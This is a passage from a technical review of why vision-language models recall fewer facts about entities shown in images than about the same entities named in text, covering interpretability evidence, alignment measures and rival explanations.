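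The effect is weakest in the models with the largest gaps, which the two-hop account is meant to explain. LLaVA-MORE-8B gained as much with names as with images, so its gap stayed at 18 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse with images while its backbone improved, and its gap grew from 11 to 17 points. Venhoff and colleagues say that reasoning often led to less structured responses, which could lower a model's score even when it could recall the answer. A small LLaVA model may also have trouble following the instructions. But these models had named every entity in the recognition test, so writing the name should have helped them more if its absence were the only obstacle.

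Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, gains 15 points, far more than its original gap of 2. Reasoning may have recovered facts that the small gap did not reflect. Describing the picture could also have brought out more visible clues, or the VLM may know more than its original backbone.

Accuracy alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Min and colleagues point out that Venhoff and colleagues judged the reasoning only by its effect on the final answer, so it isn't known how often the models wrote the right name. The image prompt also allowed one more sentence of reasoning than the text prompt. A clearer test would compare a prompt that asks for only the name before the answer with one that asks for a description without the name.

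Paraselli and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting had little effect on the tendency to prefer stored facts when the entity is in a picture. If a name the model writes worked just like a name in the prompt, the difference between pictures and names should have shrunk. Their study measures which of two answers a model prefers, so it doesn't contradict the gains in recall, but it suggests that writing the name doesn't make a picture equivalent to a name in the prompt.

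Even when reasoning closes the gap completely, the model has recalled the fact from a name it generated, so the direct route from image to fact may be no better than before. Ashok and colleagues give several reasons why this matters. Writing a description takes extra tokens, and a description of a crowded picture may leave out the object that a later question is about. A model that depends on text for its facts may also give the text too much weight when text and image conflict. The extra tokens matter less for models that already reason at length by default, but the other reasons still apply.

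Supplying the name from outside has the same limitation. Vo and colleagues used their probes to predict why a model would fail on each question, then chose a remedy to match, such as rewriting the question, helping with recognition or providing external facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Some of these remedies supply information that the model lacked, so the gain doesn't measure how well the model recalls its own facts from images.

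### Training images to evoke facts

Ashok and colleagues propose changing the stage of training that connects the vision encoder to the backbone. In LLaVA, this stage adjusts the projection layer so that the backbone can produce a caption for each image. They suggest adding factual questions about the entities in the captions, so that training also rewards image tokens that lead the backbone to the right fact. They did not test the proposal.

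LLaVA's projection layer processes each image patch separately. It can change how a patch encodes the entity's identity for the backbone, but it can't combine parts of a face from several patches. Training this layer is therefore most likely to work if the encoder has already identified the entity but the early MLP layers can't use the result. If the backbone has to assemble the identity from many patches, the training may not make it do so any earlier. The layer might also learn particular answers instead of a general link to stored knowledge. To detect this, researchers would need to test entities and facts that were absent from the training questions.

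*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a very similar training method, which keeps the vision encoder and language model fixed and trains only the projection layer on images with questions and answers. The paper reports accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. This difference measures how much the image helps, but not whether the model recalls as much from a picture as from a name, so the proposal still needs a test on matched pairs.

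Studies that teach models new facts give some reason for doubt. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) reports that knowledge a model learns through one type of input doesn't readily carry over to the other.

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same after training models on either a picture or a description of each persona in a set. More varied training examples reduced overfitting, but neither they nor larger models improved the rate of transfer. Ashok and colleagues' proposal differs somewhat because it would connect images to facts that the backbone already holds.

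The projection layer may also be the wrong part to train. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, to improve answers to questions presented as pictures of text. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with images from 30.71 to 92.72 percent, level with its accuracy on ordinary text. Training only the language model achieved the full gain, while training only the vision encoder raised accuracy to 85.29 percent. The result may not extend to photographs of entities, because a model reading a picture of text doesn't have to recognise a face or a building. Matched pairs could be used to test this, with the model's correct answer from the name as the training target for the photograph.

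Min and colleagues trained models to recognize entities using a method called ClueRL. It samples eight responses to each request to name an entity and rewards the correct ones, with an additional reward for the words in the reasoning that mention a distinctive visual detail. Training included no factual questions, yet average accuracy on three sets of them rose by 2.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 1.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B. These models write out their reasoning, so they probably improved because they wrote the correct name more often, and still recalled the fact from text.

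## What a recall gap shows about modality alignment

Researchers use "aligned" for at least four properties, and a recall gap directly measures only one of them. Even so, they often take a gap as a sign that a model aligns images and text poorly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a smaller gap could mean better alignment between the vision encoder's vectors and the language model's. Venhoff and colleagues conclude more firmly that poor alignment in the early layers causes the gap in LLaVA models.

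### Four meanings of "aligned"

In the simplest sense, a model is aligned if it gives the same answer to a question about Stonehenge whether it receives the name or a photograph. Ashok and colleagues expect this of a consistently grounded system.

"Aligned" can also mean that the two inputs lead to similar vectors. Let hᵢ(x) be the hidden state that input x produces at layer i. The vectors are aligned if, for some pair of layers i and j:

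similarity(hᵢ(photograph of Stonehenge), hⱼ("Stonehenge")) > similarity(hᵢ(photograph of Stonehenge), hⱼ(another name))

A stricter version requires similar vectors at the same depth, so that i = j. The two-hop account depends on this version, because the early layers can add facts about a photographed entity the way they do for a named one only if the photograph and the name have similar vectors by that depth.

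Finally, a model may use the same components for images and text, which is what Nikankin and colleagues measure with circuits.

A model can recall facts equally well from names and pictures without storing them in shared components. For example, it might have learned every fact twice, once in neurons that respond to names and once in neurons that respond to pictures. Shared components also don't guarantee equal recall. A model might have a single store of facts that names reach immediately but pictures reach only after a slow recognition step, so it would still fail to recall some facts when given pictures.

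Real models show similar combinations. Qwen2-VL-7B scores only 5.4 points lower with images than with names on Nikankin and colleagues' factual questions, although its circuits for images and names hardly overlap at the entity's tokens. To produce an answer, the LLaVA models rely on the same late layers as their text-only backbones, but they recall far fewer facts. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens entering a backbone most resemble the states that words reach several layers later.

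### From a recall gap to misalignment

The argument from a recall gap to misalignment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model recognised the entity in the image.
2. The model knows the fact.
3. The question is equally clear with the image and with the name.
4. The image gives no other clue to the answer, helpful or misleading.
5. The difference in accuracy therefore comes from how the entity's identity reaches the stored fact.

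The first premise fails if a model passes the recognition test with only a rough idea of what the image shows. A model may also name the entity when asked to but fail to identify it when asked for a fact about it. This second case weakens the argument less, because that failure is part of what researchers want to explain.

A lucky guess can break the second premise, which is why the named question needs a second, independent attempt.

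The name can be less clear than the image, although discussions of the third premise usually assume the reverse. Paraselli and colleagues found that models recalled less about artworks from their titles than from pictures, so they added the year of completion to each title. Many paintings share a title, so a title alone may not identify one. If PopVQA's questions give only the title, this ambiguity could explain part of Qwen2-VL's 16.8-point advantage with pictures of paintings. An unclear name makes a recall gap look smaller, so this failure of the premise can hide a problem with images.

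The fourth premise fails when a picture reveals the answer or misleads the model. Paraselli and colleagues worried that a model could infer LeBron James's occupation from his basketball jersey. They repeated their analysis separately for buildings and artworks, where the country or artist is much harder to guess from appearance, and found broadly the same pattern.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the two versions don't differ in any other way, such as in prompt length or in the model that supplies the textual score.

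Even if every premise holds, a recall gap does not show that the vectors are misaligned. A model might represent Robin Williams the same way by layer 15 whether it gets his name or his photograph, and still fail to recall the fact from the photograph because his identity reaches the question's tokens too late. The gap shows only that the model answers unequally well from names and images, so claims about vectors, depth or components need evidence from inside the model.

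### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A recall gap of zero does not show good alignment either. Separate components can produce equal scores, and questions a model answers correctly only with names can be offset by others it answers correctly only with images. Paraselli and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample, because the models in their study treat names and images differently even for facts they can recall from both.

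The dataset has 37,970 pairs of an entity and a false statement about it: 2,856 for celebrities, 16,230 for buildings and 18,884 for artworks. Each question follows a passage containing the false statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The prompt asks the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, so neither the passage's answer nor the one the model recalls is simply a mistake.

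For each model, Paraselli and colleagues kept only the facts that it could give without a passage, whether it was shown the name or the picture. This left more than 1,000 pairs for every model, and the recall gap on those pairs is zero by construction.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the stored fact instead of the passage, for the three relations that Paraselli and colleagues studied most closely.

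| Model | Celebrity's occupation, name / picture | Building's country, name / picture | Artwork's artist, name / picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 / 24.6 | 2.2 / 83.0 | 5.6 / 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 2.9 | 13.1 / 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 / 77.2 | 88.8 / 98.9 | 25.9 / 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 59.8 / 74.5 | 91.1 / 98.3 | 37.4 / 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 / 60.7 | 21.8 / 34.8 | 4.0 / 52.2 |
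| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.0 / 59.9 | 80.9 / 83.4 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 / 21.6 | 35.2 / 55.5 | 14.5 / 24.5 |

Every model except Gemma-3-27B gave the stored fact more often when shown a picture of the entity than when given its name. The table covers the relations with the largest differences, so the pattern is less general than it appears there. Paraselli and colleagues tested eight relations in seven models, for 56 comparisons. The stored fact was more common with the picture in 28 of them, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero, and less common in three. Birth years showed almost no difference in most models.

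A recall gap of zero may tell us little about modality alignment. Both Gemma models have a gap of exactly zero in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark, but only Gemma-3-12B treats names and pictures very differently here.

### How late recognition could have opposite effects

The conflict results seem at odds with the recall gap. Models often fail to recall facts from a picture when no passage contradicts those facts, but when a passage does contradict a fact, a picture makes them more likely to answer with the fact anyway. Paraselli and colleagues attribute the second effect to late recognition too.

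They tested the explanation by blocking the entity's tokens from attending to the passage, first in the lowest layer and then in more of the layers above it. With a named entity, this moved the model's preference strongly towards the stored fact. Most of the shift disappeared when they restored the entity's MLP outputs to their values without the block. With a pictured entity, the block made little difference. This fits their account that early attention to the passage suppresses stored facts for names but not for pictures.

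Late recognition could then have both effects. If nothing contradicts the stored fact, recall is worse because the model recognises the entity too late to use some of the layers that add facts. If a passage does contradict it, recognition also comes too late for the early attention that would have linked the entity to the passage, so the passage doesn't override any stored fact that the model does retrieve.

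This is more plausible than it first appears, because Paraselli and colleagues kept only facts that the model could recall from the picture, whereas a recall gap comes from facts that it could not. But it still requires the model to recognise the entity early enough for some MLP layers to add the fact and too late for the passage to suppress them.

Another of their experiments points to a simpler explanation. They replaced the name in the passage with a picture, so that the passage gave the location of "the entity pictured". When the question gave the entity's name, the models answered with the stored fact more often, although a name needs no visual recognition. When the question showed the same picture as the passage, the models followed the passage more often, although nothing suggests that they recognised the entity any sooner. A different picture of the same entity had a weaker effect.

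The deciding factor seems to be whether the passage and the question present the entity in the same form. Paraselli and colleagues similarly conclude that the passage can suppress recall of the stored fact only if the two representations of the entity match in early layers. This requires alignment at the same depth, which can fail even if recognition is fast. A mismatch would also explain why Venhoff and colleagues' probes could identify the object from the first layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the models in which Paraselli and colleagues infer slow recognition. A probe can learn to identify an entity from a vector that is very different from the vector for its name.

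### Cosine similarity at the input

The most direct evidence that image and word vectors are misaligned comes from the image tokens that enter the backbone. Venhoff and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet pictures through LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, sampled 10,000 image tokens from each model and compared them with the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. The absolute cosine similarity averaged about 0.06 to 0.08, where 0 means perpendicular. They conclude that image tokens occupy a space almost perpendicular to that of words, and that this is why the early layers fail to recall facts from images.

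The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. An image token from a photograph of a snake should be close to "snake" and far from nearly everything else in the vocabulary, so its average similarity to all words would be low even if the model aligned it perfectly. The average similarity between one word and all the others would be the natural baseline, but the paper doesn't give it. For random directions in a space of d dimensions, the expected value is:

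average |cosine| ≈ √(2 / (πd))

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.012. The measured similarity is roughly five or six times higher, though that may only be because all the vectors share a common direction.

An image token can also have a low similarity to every word vector and still lie in the space they span. For example, an equal mixture of 200 perpendicular word vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/√200, or 0.07, with each of them. LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 32,000 word vectors, which almost certainly span all 4,096 dimensions, so any image token can be written as a combination of them.

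In *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Words* (2024), researchers replaced the image features in a specially trained VLM with such mixtures of word embeddings, and the model understood images almost as well as before. This suggests that the mixtures can carry much of what a picture contains. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary LLaVA models, which didn't have that training.

Venhoff and colleagues also report similarity figures only for models with large recall gaps, not for Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If image tokens in Gemma and Qwen were just as unlike words, low similarity at the input could not explain why LLaVA recalls less.

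### How alignment changes with depth

A different method gives better evidence that the early layers treat images and text differently. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a vision encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, and trained only a linear projection between them. Because the language model's weights never changed, any match between images and text had to use features it had already learned from text.

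To look for those features, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few features out of a large set. Other researchers had trained these SAEs on the same language model's processing of text, and many of the features have written descriptions. Venhoff and colleagues made three measurements at each layer:

- **Reconstruction error** is the average squared distance between an image token's state and the SAE's reconstruction of it. A large error means that the state is unlike those the model produces for text.
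- **Sparsity** is the share of features that the SAE needs for the reconstruction. Text normally needs few.
- **Matching descriptions** are a check on meaning. GPT-4o judged whether any of the three most active features had a description that strongly matched something in the picture.

They used 5,000 examples for the first two measures and 1,000 for the third, and compared the results with text that contained the same information. All three measures settled at around layer 18. Before that layer, the image tokens didn't resemble anything the SAEs had learned from text.

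The early layers could still process such tokens usefully. The model answered 39.6 percent of questions correctly on GQA, which tests understanding of what pictures show, compared with 62.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers had also adjusted the backbone. So a language model trained only on text can extract much of use from vectors that don't resemble its own. But GQA doesn't require the model to recall facts about an entity. A backbone trained on images might also match image vectors to its own in earlier layers, and Venhoff and colleagues leave such models to future work.

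### A shared space in the middle layers

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, code, sound or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from the separate senses.

They avoid the problem with average cosine similarity by testing whether a picture is closer to its own caption than to other captions:

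difference = similarity(picture, its caption) − average similarity(picture, other captions)

With 1,000 pictures, the difference was positive in both LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, which was trained on images and text together. The hypothesis requires only that the difference be positive, which is a weak condition. The captions also describe visible scenes, so the test doesn't show that a model represents a photograph of Robin Williams near his name.

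Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this shared space. They showed Chameleon-7B images made up of two colours and replaced the hidden states for one colour with the output vector for a new colour's name minus that for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. At the best layer, it named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80 percent of 48 cases. Its naming of the untouched colour shows that the intervention didn't simply make it repeat the new word. Later layers can evidently use a word's vector in place of a picture's, at least for four basic colours.

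A model can represent pictures and names in a shared space in its middle layers and still have a large recall gap. If the early layers add facts to a name, the name reaches that space with those facts attached, while a picture may reach it with only the entity's identity. Wu and colleagues found that English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning also match most clearly in the middle layers. Differences in the early layers are therefore common in these models and don't show on their own that a model handles pictures badly.

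### Rival explanations of the gap

At least four explanations of the recall gap remain possible. The best known is late recognition, supported mainly by the finding that models whose question tokens reveal the entity late also have large gaps. It has less support within a single model, since in LLaVA-MORE-8B the gap was about as large for entities the model seemed to identify early as for the others.

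When Paraselli and colleagues back-patched Gemma-3-12B by copying later image-token states into its first layer, the model followed a contradictory passage almost as often as it did when given names. Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the same model and closed only 13 percent of its gap in factual recall, although they also tried copying states into early layers. The experiments used different questions and copied the states differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, copying later image states into early layers seems to change how the model treats the passage much more than it improves recall.

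Poor transfer from the image tokens to the question's tokens accounts for both results. If the identity is present in the image tokens but the question's tokens pick it up late, neither easier recognition nor back-patching would help much. Cohen and colleagues observed that models often answer with the subject's own name. In those cases the identity did reach the answer, so transfer would have to be late, or in a form that doesn't lead the model to recall the fact, rather than absent. Nobody has yet shown that delivering only the identity to the question's tokens sooner restores recall. Venhoff and colleagues' insertion experiment comes closest, but the MLP outputs they inserted may already have contained the answer.

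Too little visual training could be the underlying cause of late recognition or late transfer. This would fit the small gaps in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Ashok and colleagues found a gap in models with very different designs, and infer that the models never fully learn to recall facts from images, rather than losing the ability during training. They acknowledge that they can't say which design decision is responsible. The amount of training is unlikely to explain everything, because Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B respond so differently to contradictory passages.

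The fourth possibility is that models pass the recognition test without recognising the entity. This probably inflates the gap where the test is lenient, such as when it gives the right name and asks for a yes or no. It is a poor explanation for most of the loss in LLaVA models, which had to produce the name themselves. The gap was also no smaller for the entities that LLaVA-MORE-8B identified early, which it presumably recognises most securely. Models also failed at sums with handwritten digits that they had named correctly.

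The evidence best supports the view that LLaVA models fail to get the entity's identity to the right layers in a usable form, probably because their visual training was light. It doesn't settle whether the identity arrives too late or in the wrong form. Late recognition is harder to defend as an explanation for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because probes can read at least the kind of object from their first layers. These models still miss some facts with images that they recall with names, but this may have more to do with transfer, lenient recognition tests and ordinary variation between attempts.

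Researchers could separate these explanations by training several VLMs from the same backbone and vision encoder, varying only the amount of visual training. If more training shrinks the gap, they could check whether the entity's identity reaches the question's tokens at an earlier layer, or at the same layer but in a form closer to the name.
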